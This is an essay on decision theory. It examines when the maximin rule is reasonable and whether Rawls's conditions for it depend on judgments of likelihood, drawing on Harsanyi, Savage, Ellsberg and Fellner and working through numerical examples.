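# When Maximin Is Reasonable and Whether Its Conditions Presuppose Judgments of Likelihood

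## What is maximin, and what counts as a likelihood judgment?

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser does not know how things will turn out. It picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best, and its name comes from taking the maximum of the options' minimums. The rule does not use probabilities, which is both its attraction and the main complaint against it. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who follows maximin acts as if the worst case were certain. The political philosopher John Rawls, who gave the rule a prominent place in his theory of justice, thought it a poor guide to most choices and reasonable only in special circumstances. It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone can recognise those circumstances without first judging how likely the bad outcomes are.

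### Options, states and expected utility

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, breaks a choice down into options, states and outcomes. An option is something the chooser can do. A state is a way the world might be that the chooser does not control and that determines what each option leads to. An outcome is the result of an option in a particular state. In *Decision Theory* (1994), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates these terms with the decision whether to take an umbrella on a trip. The numbers in his example are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the chooser.

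| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 15 (dry clothes, heavy suitcase) | 15 (dry clothes, heavy suitcase) |
| Leave it at home | 0 (soaked clothes, light suitcase) | 18 (dry clothes, light suitcase) |

The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by the probability of its state. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. Taking it is worth 15 whatever the weather, so the traveller should leave it at home. If the chance of rain is 50%, leaving it is worth only 9, so the traveller should take it. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is one in six.

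The traveller can use weather records to estimate those probabilities, but must still judge how far the records apply to this place on this day. Many decision theorists therefore work with subjective probability, a person's own degree of confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how choices can reveal such confidence. If someone can bet on a coin landing heads or tails for the same prize, and she strictly prefers the bet on heads, she presumably thinks heads is more likely.

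### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Choices differ in how much the chooser knows. In a decision under risk, she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette. In a decision under uncertainty, she knows the possible outcomes but has no usable probabilities for them. In a decision under ignorance, she does not know all the possible outcomes.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, but authors still use the terminology differently. The definitions above follow the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, which also counts partial or imprecise probabilities as uncertainty. Hansson uses "ignorance" when the outcomes are known but nothing is known about their probabilities, and "unknown possibilities" when the list of outcomes is incomplete.

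Most real choices fall somewhere between risk and total uncertainty. When Hansson left home one morning without an umbrella, he didn't know the probability of rain, but he was sure it was between 5% and 99%. Ignorance is different because some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. Suppose someone proposes to release a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common one and will displace it. Biologists rule out every harm that anyone can name, including soil erosion and disease. Hansson thinks it would still not be irrational to refuse because the worm may do some harm nobody has thought of.

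Maximin is a rule for decisions under uncertainty. It requires less information than expected utility does, since the chooser needs neither probabilities nor measured utilities, only a ranking of the outcomes from better to worse. But she must be able to list the outcomes to find the worst one.

### The rule at work

Rawls illustrated maximin in 1971 with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The table covers three decisions, d1 to d3, and three circumstances, c1 to c3, which are states in the sense above. The last column gives the worst result in each row, which decision theorists call the option's security level.

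| | c1 | c2 | c3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The worst outcome is a loss of $700 under d1, a loss of $800 under d2, and a gain of $500 under d3, so maximin selects d3. If c2 obtains, the chooser gets $200 less than d1 would have brought, and if c3 obtains, $600 less than d2 would have brought. These shortfalls don't affect the verdict. Even if the 14 in the middle row were 14,000, maximin would still select d3, because only the worst entry in each row counts.

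The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. In work from the 1940s that includes *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945), he proposed judging statistical procedures by their worst possible performance. John von Neumann had earlier used the same idea for play against an intelligent opponent, and Wald applied it to "games against nature", in which nobody is trying to make the chooser lose.

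As a general policy, maximin looks far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up 8 units in the better scenario to gain 1 in the worse. If the chooser also knew that the better scenario for both options had a probability of 99%, the expected utilities would be 6.99 and 14.9, and following maximin would be hard to defend. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, by the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, gives a more extreme example with ten states. One option yields 3 in every state. Each of its three rivals averages about 450 across the states but yields 0, 1 or 2 in its worst one, so maximin selects the option that always yields 3. Defenders of the rule attach conditions to it because of examples like these.

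### Numbers, ranges, comparisons and cut-offs

A likelihood judgment is any judgment about how probable something is. It need not be a number, and people who say they have no probabilities often make looser likelihood judgments.

The plainest likelihood judgment is a single number. In a textbook chapter on degrees of belief, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum mentions a physicist who is 90% confident that nuclear fusion is a viable source of energy. A range is less precise. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a probability of rain between 0.1 and 0.4. On Hansson's umbrella table, that range does not determine whether to take the umbrella, because the tipping point of one in six lies inside it. A range from 0.01 to 0.05 would be enough to decide on leaving the umbrella at home, although the traveller still could not name a single figure.

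Even a comparison, which looks more modest still, can guide a decision as a number would if one of the things compared has a known probability. Titelbaum's example of a comparison is being more confident in fission as an energy source than in fusion. A traveller who thinks rain less likely than rolling a six with a fair die has in effect put the chance of rain below one in six, and on the umbrella table she should leave the umbrella behind. Konek (2019) reports in *Comparative Probabilities* that many Bayesians, who model belief with probabilities, use judgments of the form "X is at least as likely as Y" to explain what a numerical degree of belief is. A person who makes enough mutually consistent comparisons may have committed herself to nearly as much as someone who states figures.

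A cut-off separates possibilities likely enough to count from those the chooser may ignore. It can be explicit, such as a policy of disregarding anything less probable than one in a million, or implicit in a word like "serious". Hansson describes a relative of maximin, developed by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, that includes a cut-off. The chooser considers several probability estimates for the states and judges how reliable each one is. She drops those below a chosen level of reliability as "not being serious possibilities". She then finds the lowest expected utility that the remaining estimates give each option, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. If every estimate is equally reliable, the procedure becomes ordinary maximin. If only one has any reliability, it becomes ordinary expected utility. This cut-off applies to probability estimates rather than to outcomes,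 but it shows how much can depend on where a cut-off is set.

### Is "it could happen" a likelihood judgment?

That leaves the bare judgment that something is possible. Maximin requires this judgment because someone has to decide which states to include in the table.

Judging that "it could happen" is arguably a likelihood judgment. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an agent considers a proposition possible just when she gives it a probability greater than zero. Hansson similarly describes the situation in which maximin applies as one of "unknown non-zero probabilities". On this reading, "it could happen" is a probability cut-off like any other, set at zero.

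But the chooser learns almost nothing from a cut-off at zero. A probability above zero may be nine in ten or one in a trillion, and it is consistent with either choice in the umbrella table. Someone who calls an outcome possible may also mean only that nothing she knows rules it out, which is a claim about her evidence and involves no degree of likelihood. And if bare possibility counted as a likelihood judgment, every decision rule that starts from a list of states would rest on likelihood judgments, so the charge that maximin does so would be true but of little interest. The useful meaning of "likelihood judgment" is therefore the narrower one, which covers numbers, ranges, comparisons and cut-offs above zero.

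The difficulty is that a claim about what can happen is seldom about possibility alone. A smoker who is told that cigarettes can kill may reply that thousands of things can kill, including eggs, meat and milk if the newspapers are right, and that nobody can give up all of them. Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty*, uses this exchange to show that the "can" in such warnings is sometimes open to clarification. The natural clarification compares likelihoods, since it says that cigarettes are much more likely to kill than eggs.

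A similar shift in meaning appears in formal accounts of maximin. Sniedovich insists that the uncertainty in Wald's models is free of probability, likelihood, plausibility, chance and belief, and that the chooser knows only that the true state is somewhere on the list. Yet Sniedovich also defines the list as containing all the "possible/plausible" states under consideration, and a state can be possible without being plausible. If the list holds only plausible states, someone has already removed the implausible ones, and may have used a likelihood judgment to do it. Applying maximin to the finished list would then require no likelihood judgments, but making the list might.

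### Three claims about maximin and probability

Critics who say that maximin tacitly relies on probabilities may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that a maximin user's choices can be described as if they rested on a probability. Hansson imagines the winner of a television contest whose prize is a week's holiday in a secret place. For all she knows, the probability of rain there is anything from 0 to 1. Following maximin, she packs an umbrella. An onlooker who assumes that she maximises expected utility will infer that she puts the chance of rain at one in six or higher, which does follow from that assumption. It is easy to describe a single choice this way, but much harder to find one probability that fits all of a person's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that this can be done for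 anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms. Whether a habitual maximin user's preferences obey them is a further question.

A stronger claim is that the contestant believes rain has at least that probability. This does not follow from the description. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences which fit a set of subjective probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, so someone can be describable in terms of probabilities without having them. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, adds a distinction between rules for forming beliefs and rules for selecting actions. Pierre-Simon Laplace's principle of insufficient reason is a rule for forming beliefs: with no reason to favour either state, the contestant should give rain a probability of one half. (If she splits rain into "a little" and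 "a lot", the same principle gives rain two thirds, which is a well-known problem for it.) Maximin only selects an action, so a contestant who follows it can pack the umbrella and truthfully say she has no opinion about the chance of rain.

Not everyone will accept this separation. Many economists have been suspicious of any talk of beliefs beyond what a person's preferences reveal, and for them the belief claim may add little to the description. Elliott, in the draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, also asks whether Zynda's alternative descriptions pick out different states of mind or only restate the usual description in another notation. Still, the contestant's "no opinion" seems intelligible, and anyone whose theory treats it as a disguised opinion about rain needs to argue for that reading.

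The remaining claim is that nobody can check whether the conditions for using maximin hold without making a likelihood judgment. Suppose the organisers reveal that the destination is a desert. Packing the umbrella because rain is the worst case would now be a little silly, since the contestant has good reason to think rain improbable. So before relying on maximin, she has to check that she has no information of this kind. It is not obvious whether noticing that she lacks such information is itself a likelihood judgment. If it is, she makes a likelihood judgment before she applies the rule, even if she never forms a belief about the chance of rain and no single probability fits her choices.

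The sections below test all three claims, starting with the description claim, on which Harsanyi's objection draws.

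## Does maximin treat the worst case as certain?

Harsanyi's objection is a stronger version of the claim that an onlooker can describe a maximin user's choices as if they rested on a probability. He said that maximin users choose as if the worst case had a probability of one, or close to it. The objection came out of a dispute about justice. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked what principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what place they would occupy in it. He argued that people in this imaginary situation, which he called the original position, would choose roughly as maximin directs, judging each possible society by how its worst-off members fare. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepted the thought experiment, which he had used himself in the 1950s, but considered maximin a bad decision rule. The people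 in his version assume an equal chance of being in any position and maximise expected utility, so they choose the society with the highest average utility.

### The two jobs and the two bets

Harsanyi's main example is a choice between two jobs. Someone who lives in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so she would have to fly. The worst outcome of the Chicago offer is death in a plane crash, and the worst outcome of the New York offer is a poor job. (Harsanyi stipulates that she runs no other risk of dying soon, since otherwise both offers would have the same worst outcome.) Maximin therefore selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much she prefers the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get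 married.

He traces the problem to a failure of continuity. A continuous rule responds gradually to changes in probability. Suppose, for illustration, that dying has a utility of 0, the New York job 99 and the Chicago job 100. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, the Chicago offer has an expected utility of 99.9999, which approaches 100 as the chance shrinks towards zero. Maximin values the same offer at 0 as long as a crash is possible, and at 100 once it is impossible. A remote event therefore decides the choice, "regardless of how little probability you are willing to assign" to it.

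This is a strong objection to using maximin for a flight, because the traveller has good reason to think a crash very improbable and maximin ignores that information. But the example does not show what she should do if she knew nothing about the chance of a crash. To extend the objection to that case, Harsanyi needs to show that a rational chooser always has a probability to use.

That is the purpose of his second example, a choice between two bets. One pays $100 if candidate X wins the next election, the other pays $100 if X loses, and each pays nothing otherwise. He argues that it would be irrational to refuse both, because a free chance of $100 is better than no chance. Anyone who takes the bet on X must implicitly give X's victory a probability of at least one half, and anyone who takes the bet against X must give it at most one half. Both bets have the same prizes, so how much a person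 wants the money cannot explain which bet she takes.

The example relies on Savage's theorem about preferences that obey certain axioms. Harsanyi calls these axioms rationality postulates and finds them very compelling. He concludes that any rational person must act as if she had probabilities. He grants that someone who uses maximin may never think in terms of probabilities, but argues that her behaviour amounts to "assigning probability one (or nearly one)" to the worst possibility. In the original position, she would act as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society. Harsanyi sees no rational justification for such a high probability.

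Harsanyi concedes to Rawls that maximin leads to reasonable decisions in some situations. He says that in these situations the rule is "essentially equivalent" to maximising expected utility, meaning that the options it selects have expected utilities equal or close to the highest available. Where the two rules lead to very different decisions, he thinks closer inspection always supports maximising expected utility.

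### How probable would the worst case have to be?

We can test the claim about "nearly one" by calculating, for any choice that maximin makes, how probable the bad state would have to be before someone maximising expected utility made the same choice.

In Harsanyi's example, someone who stays in New York is acting as if the chance of a crash were at least 1%. With the illustrative utilities above, the Chicago offer is worth 100 times the probability of a safe flight and the New York offer is worth 99, so the two are equal when the chance of a crash is 1%. This threshold is low because death is so much worse than a dull job. It is still far higher than the real risk on a commercial flight, but it is also far below certainty.

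Rawls's table of gains and losses, where maximin selects d3, gives higher figures that are still well short of one. Let p be the probability of c1, the state in which d1 and d2 lose money, and suppose first that all the remaining probability falls on c3. The expected gains, in hundreds of dollars, are then:

- d1: 12 − 19p
- d2: 14 − 22p
- d3: 8 − 3p

The best alternative to d3 is d2, and d3 has the higher expected gain when 19p exceeds 6, so when p exceeds 6/19, or about 0.32. If all the remaining probability is on c2 instead, the expected gains are 8 − 15p, 7 − 15p and 6 − p. The best alternative is then d1, and d3 has the higher expected gain when p exceeds 1/7, or about 0.14. Any other split of the remaining probability between c2 and c3 gives a threshold between these two figures. So an onlooker who sees someone choose d3 and assumes she maximises expected gain can infer only that she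 gives c1 a probability of at least 1/7.

The table also supports Harsanyi's concession. If the three circumstances are equally probable, d3 has an expected gain of $633, against $433 for each of the others, so maximin and maximizing expected gain both select d3. Equal probabilities are a fair test between Harsanyi and Rawls because Harsanyi uses them in his version of the original position and notes that Rawls accepts them as reasonable under complete ignorance, if one is going to use probabilities at all.

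Rawls stresses that the entries in his table are sums of money, not utilities. For most people, an extra $100 matters more when they are losing money than when they are already well ahead. Taking that into account would lower the thresholds further, because d3 avoids the losses and gives up only some of the larger gains.

So far the charge looks exaggerated. It looks much better on another example, which Rawls himself supplied. He considers a series of choices between two rows, one choice for each whole number n:

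- Row 1 pays 0 in the first state and n in the second.
- Row 2 pays 1/n in the first state and 1 in the second.

The worst outcome in row 1 is 0. The worst in row 2 is 1/n, since 1/n is never more than the row's other outcome, 1. Because 1/n is always above 0, maximin selects row 2 for every n. If p is the probability of the first state, row 1 has an expected value of n(1 − p) and row 2 has an expected value of p/n + (1 − p). Row 2 has the higher expected value only if the odds of the first state, p/(1 − p), exceed n(n − 1).

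| n | Row 1 | Row 2 | Probability of the first state above which row 2 has the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 or 2 | 0.5 or 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0 or 3 | 0.33 or 1 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0 or 10 | 0.1 or 1 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0 or 100 | 0.01 or 1 | 0.9999 |

At n = 10, someone using maximin gives up 9 in the second state to secure 0.1 in the first. If the states are equally probable, the expected value is 5 for row 1 and 0.55 for row 2. No probability of the first state short of certainty justifies choosing row 2 for every n, because however close to one that probability is, row 1 is the better choice once n is large enough.

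Harsanyi's charge is therefore true of a policy of following maximin whatever the numbers, at least in problems like those in the series, where the same state is the bad one for both options. But it doesn't apply to many of the single choices that maximin recommends. For example, someone can consistently choose d3 in Rawls's table while thinking c1 rather unlikely.

Rawls conceded this, writing that at some point in the series it must become irrational not to choose the first row. He introduced the series while answering an objection to his principle of fair distribution, which was that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should not depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that such cases do not arise in practice, because his other principles and a competitive economy would prevent them. That reply may save the principle of distribution, but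 it does not defend maximin as a decision rule, because a chooser cannot count on avoiding problems with payoffs like these.

### When each option has a different worst state

In the series, the first state is the worse one for both rows, so "acting as if the worst were certain" describes a single, coherent belief. In many choices, however, the options do worst in different states. Suppose option A yields a utility of 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, while option B yields 9 in the first and 1 in the second. Maximin selects B because B's worst outcome is 1 and A's is 0. But A does worst in the first state and B does worst in the second. To treat the worst as certain for both options, the chooser would have to be certain of both states, although only one can obtain.

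It would also be odd to explain her choice by certainty about either state. If she were sure of the first state, she would choose B, but she would expect 9 from it, not its worst outcome of 1. If she were sure of the second, she would choose A, contrary to maximin. An expected-utility maximiser would choose B if she thought the first state at least as probable as the second.

The same difficulty appears in Harsanyi's election bets. The worst case for the bet on X is that X loses, and the worst case for the bet against X is that X wins. A person who gave probability one to each bet's worst case would be certain both that X will lose and that X will win.

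Maximin can even select an option that no probability would make best by expected utility. Suppose we add option C, which yields 2 in both states. Maximin selects C because 2 is better than the worst outcome of A or B. But C has a higher expected utility than A only if the first state's probability is above 0.8, and a higher expected utility than B only if that probability is below 0.125. Whatever the probability, either A or B has an expected utility of at least 5. The choice of C looks bad, and Harsanyi could fairly use it as a further example against maximin, but it doesn't come from overestimating the probability of either state.

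Maximin would make sense in such cases if the world responded to the choice. If an opponent could see which option the chooser had picked and then select the state, A would bring 0, B would bring 1, and C would be the sensible pick. Rawls similarly says that his principles of justice are those a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign her a place in society. But he adds that the people in the original position do not believe this, because they "should not reason from false premises". The weather and the outcome of an election do not respond to anyone's choice of option either.

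Harsanyi's description works best in the original position. If the relevant possibility is "I turn out to be the worst-off person", it is the same in every society being compared, even if different people would be worst off in each. Someone could then coherently be certain of it, though that would be a strange belief.

### Weights and beliefs

The most direct reply to Harsanyi is that an as-if probability is not a belief, since a person can give the worst outcome weight in a decision without thinking it likely. A rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 illustrates this. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that the rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives maximin. The weight applies to each option's worst outcome, whichever state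 it occurs in, so it is not the probability of a state.

The choice between A, B and C shows that giving an outcome a large weight is different from giving it a high probability. If each option's worst outcome has weight w and its best has weight 1 − w, the scores are 10 − 10w for A, 9 − 8w for B and 2 for C. C has the highest score once w is above 7/8. So a weight "near one" on the worst outcome reproduces maximin's choice, although no probability can. Harsanyi was right that maximin gives extreme importance to the worst case, but he went too far in calling that importance a probability.

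Someone might give the worst case such importance out of ambiguity aversion or risk avoidance, which *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when one cannot assign sharp probabilities. Risk avoidance means paying more attention to worse scenarios. A risk avoider may be sure that a coin is fair and still turn down an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, because she gives the loss more weight than its probability of one half. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, calls maximin "extremely risk-averse or pessimistic", but a risk-averse person need not expect things to go badly, as a pessimist in the ordinary sense does.

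Harsanyi writes that a maximin user acts "as if" the worst will happen, not that she consciously believes it. He says she chooses a probability "at least implicitly", and allows that she may not think about probabilities at all. But he argues that if maximin leads her to a foolish decision because it "amounts to grossly overestimating" the worst case, she faces the consequences whether or not she explicitly assigned a probability.

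That answer is convincing when there is a basis for estimating the probability. The traveller who turns down the Chicago job loses an excellent career over a risk she could have looked up, and having no false belief about that risk does not make up for the loss. The answer is less convincing when nobody has any basis for a probability, because we can't say that someone has overestimated a probability without a better estimate to compare with hers. Harsanyi would assign equal probabilities for a person who knows nothing, but whether she may refuse to start from them is the point in dispute. So the reply succeeds against the claim that maximin users hold an absurd belief, but it does not show that their choices are good.

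### Must a rational chooser have a probability?

Harsanyi's case against the person who claims to have no probabilities rests on the postulates behind the betting argument. He states two of them. The first is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. The second is that a more valuable prize is better than a less valuable one if the probability of winning is the same. He calls the rest "somewhat more technical" but equally compelling, and does not state them.

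Plain maximin violates the postulate about prizes. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads, another pays $1 if it lands heads, and both pay nothing on tails. Maximin ranks the two tickets equally. It also ranks each election bet equally with refusing both, since the worst result in every case is getting nothing. A simple way to repair this defect is to compare the next worst outcomes when the worst are equal. Harsanyi mentions that Rawls favours such a tie-break for comparing societies. With this tie-break, a maximin user prefers the $100 ticket to the $1 ticket and either election bet to no bet, and she obeys both postulates that Harsanyi states.

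Her choices still don't fit any single probability. If she is offered a certain $10 in place of the election bets, she will take it, because either bet might pay nothing. Yet whatever probability X has of winning, one of the two bets has at least an even chance of paying $100. Unless $10 is worth more to her than an even chance of $100, no probability for X's victory explains why she turns down both. So the two postulates are not enough to guarantee that her choices fit a probability. That also requires the technical postulates, which are much easier to doubt.

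Decision theorists have since worked out what it would mean to doubt them. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, restate a theory that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. It has six axioms. Among other things, they require a person's preferences to be complete and transitive, and to be continuous, in the sense that tiny changes in what the options pay cannot reverse a strict preference. Anyone who satisfies all six chooses as if she had a set of probability distributions. She works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result. If the set contains only one distribution, she maximises expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, she follows maximin, which therefore satisfies all six axioms. (The continuity that Harsanyi says maximin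 violates concerns changes in probability and not in payoffs.)

The theory departs from expected utility over the value of hedging. If the stake is split between the two election bets, the ticket pays $50 whoever wins. When the bets are equally good and the value of money is proportional to its amount, an expected-utility maximiser must regard the split ticket as just as good as either bet. The Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms allow a preference for the split ticket. That preference seems sensible for someone who knows nothing about the election. Hurwicz thought that Savage's theory does not apply when evidence is too sparse to support probabilities.

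This is enough to block Harsanyi's argument that a rational person cannot avoid choosing a probability. It does much less to defend maximin, because a person can reject the idea of a single probability and still be far less cautious than maximin. Suppose she thinks X's chance of winning is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest expected value of each bet is then $40, so she will take a certain $50 over either bet, but not a certain $10. She will prefer the $10 to both bets only if her range extends below 0.1 and above 0.9. To prefer any certain sum, however small, as maximin requires, she must include every probability from 0 to 1. Mongin and Pivato call the controversy between Rawls and Harsanyi "fairly crude in retrospect", because each man drew too sharp a contrast between maximin and expected utility. Later theory opened up a middle ground, which is a problem for both of them. Harsanyi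 had assumed that the only alternatives to subjective probabilities were maximin and its relatives, and that these all lead to highly irrational decisions in important cases. Anyone defending maximin now has to explain why a milder form of caution would not be enough.

### Did Rawls offer maximin as a general rule?

Rawls could also reply that he never held the view Harsanyi criticizes with everyday examples, since Rawls had written in 1971 that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide" to choices under uncertainty. This reply fully answers the examples of the flight, the street and the bridge.

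In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) emphasised that the maximin criterion of fair distribution and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he set out to give reasons for the criterion that do not depend on the rule. If those reasons are good, his theory of distribution can hold even if Harsanyi is right about the rule. But separating the two does not support using the rule itself, whether for choosing principles of justice or for anything else.

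Harsanyi and Rawls also argued about the criterion of distribution, and that argument is easy to confuse with the one about probability. Harsanyi had imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Giving priority to the worst-off would mean treating the cancer patient, who would gain only a few months. Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to small-scale situations. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept", because a government allocating medical care among several hundred thousand patients faces the same choice. He seems to be right that the example does not depend on scale. But it concerns how much priority the worst-off deserve, and would be just as troubling if everyone knew all the probabilities.

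Despite the tone of their exchange, Harsanyi and Rawls agree that maximin is irrational as a general policy but sometimes gives reasonable advice. They differ over how to recognise when it does. Harsanyi's test is whether maximin does about as well as expected utility, which requires a judgment of likelihood. In Rawls's table, d3 has the highest expected gain only if c1 has a probability of at least one in seven. If c1 had a probability of 5% and c3 had the rest, choosing d3 over d2 would cost an average of $505. Someone who defends d3 on Harsanyi's terms therefore has to judge that c1 is not that improbable. She needs a cut-off for this, though not an exact probability. Rawls's conditions would have to pick out the right occasions without such a cut-off.

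## When did Rawls think maximin was reasonable?

Rawls set out his conditions in section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, while arguing that people in the original position would choose his principles of justice over utilitarianism. He thought the original position met the conditions unusually well, so its details help explain what he meant by them.

### The original position

The original position is a thought experiment about choosing principles fairly. The people in it, whom Rawls calls the parties, choose principles for their society's main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows her class, talents, religion, aims in life or attitude to risk, but they all know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Each also wants liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever her aims turn out to be. Their choice must be unanimous and final. Rawls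 concentrates on two of the options. One is his own pair of principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out in full. These guarantee everyone the same basic liberties, and allow social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off and everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions. The other is the principle of average utility, which requires institutions to make average welfare as high as possible.

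### Three conditions from Fellner

Rawls names three features of a situation that make maximin plausible, and says he borrowed them from the economist William Fellner.

Rawls's first condition for using maximin is that knowledge of likelihoods must be impossible, "or at best extremely insecure". Since maximin takes no account of probabilities, he says there must be some reason for "sharply discounting" estimates of them.

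The small-gains condition is that the chooser "cares very little, if anything" about what she could gain above the guaranteed minimum, which is the worst outcome of the option that maximin selects.

The unacceptability condition is that the rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept".

Rawls's table of gains and losses shows how the conditions work together. Maximin selects d3, which guarantees a gain of at least $500, while d1 and d2 could lose $700 or $800. Suppose someone needs $500 tomorrow to keep her home, has little use for more, and has no idea which of the three circumstances obtains. Choosing d3 then seems sensible. It seems less obvious if she could do a great deal with $1,400, if a loss of $700 would merely annoy her, or if she knows that the losses hardly ever occur. Rawls says that the conditions work best in combination, and that the paradigm case has all three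 to the highest degree. In 1971 he called maximin "a maxim, a rule of thumb" suited to special circumstances.

Rawls then argues that the original position has all three features. The veil of ignorance keeps the parties from knowing their chances. His own principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, which leaves little reason to try for more. Other conceptions of justice might lead to institutions that the parties would find intolerable.

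Maximin does not fit the parties' situation exactly, because it needs a list of outcomes, and Rawls says that the parties cannot enumerate the possible circumstances or foresee where each option would lead. They are therefore closer to ignorance than to uncertainty, as the first section defined those terms, and Rawls claims only an analogy with the maximin rule. The analogy can still work without a complete list, because the parties need to know only that Rawls's principles protect their liberties in any society that follows them, and that the principle of average utility might not.

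Fellner had no general objection to probabilities. His *Probability and profit* (1965), the book Rawls cites, is subtitled "a study of economic behavior along Bayesian lines". In an abstract, *An Operational Approach to Uncertainty, Utility, and Subjective Probability*, Fellner describes uncertainty as the element in a risky situation that the decision-maker's probability judgments "do not resolve". A person can therefore make probability judgments and still be uncertain in Fellner's sense. This kind of uncertainty is closer to Rawls's "extremely insecure" knowledge of likelihoods than to his "impossible" knowledge.

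### How insecure must an estimate be?

The knowledge condition is about the quality of evidence, not how likely anything is. An example in the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* shows that people respond to the difference. Two urns each hold 100 red or black balls. The known urn has exactly 50 of each colour, while the unknown urn may have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on.

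Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but whichever colour they are given, they would rather draw from the known urn. Likelihood cannot explain this preference. They would have to think both red and black more likely from the known urn than from the unknown one, which is impossible because the chances of red and black add up to one in each. The urns differ in how much people know about them. Ellsberg gathered these responses informally, but the example only needs to make sense, which it does.

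Someone who says she has no idea of the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn satisfies the knowledge condition without making a likelihood judgment. An onlooker could say that she gives red a probability range from 0 to 1, but that range doesn't rule out any probability.

Insecure estimates are harder to classify. Ellsberg mentions a variant in which the only evidence about the balls of unknown colour is a small sample, say one red and one black. Someone who sees that sample may estimate the chance of red at one half, just as for the known urn, but she has very little evidence. She knows for sure only that both colours are present, so the chance of red is somewhere between 1% and 99%.

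A person can often judge a probability estimate insecure without any view of the range within which the true probability might lie. She can tell that her bathroom scales are broken without having any idea what she weighs. In the same way, she can doubt the source of a forecast because the data are missing or because nobody has ever tested the method.

But distrusting an estimate is not by itself a good enough reason to ignore it. Take the traveller who would have to fly to Chicago for a better job. With the illustrative utilities in the previous section, her break-even probability, at which flying and staying have equal expected utility, is a 1% chance of a crash. Suppose her only estimate of that chance is one in a million, and it may be too low by a factor of a hundred. That is an extremely insecure estimate by ordinary standards, but even a chance a hundred times higher would be one in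 ten thousand, still far below 1%. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 10,000 to affect her decision. To set it aside as too insecure to use, she needs to think it could be that far out, and this is a view about the range in which the true chance might lie.

As a defender of Rawls could point out, "my evidence does not rule out a chance above 1%" is still a statement about evidence. But it contains a probability cut-off, and the traveller has to compare her evidence with that cut-off. So the knowledge condition is free of likelihood judgments when the evidence excludes nothing. When the evidence is poor but not worthless, as in most real choices, someone has to judge whether the little it excludes is enough to settle the matter.

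Rawls's standard for a usable probability estimate was fairly permissive. In section 28 of the 1971 book, he required probability judgments to have an objective basis in particular facts or reasonable beliefs, but he didn't insist on recorded frequencies. He granted that Bayesians have "a strong case" for using common-sense hunches systematically. His main target was the principle of insufficient reason, on which Harsanyi's equal probabilities rest. Rawls also allowed two exceptions to the parties' caution: they would take great risks on behalf of their descendants if there were no way to avoid them, or if objective information showed the probable gains to be so large that refusing would seem irresponsible. A chooser has to look at the probabilities to know whether the second exception applies.

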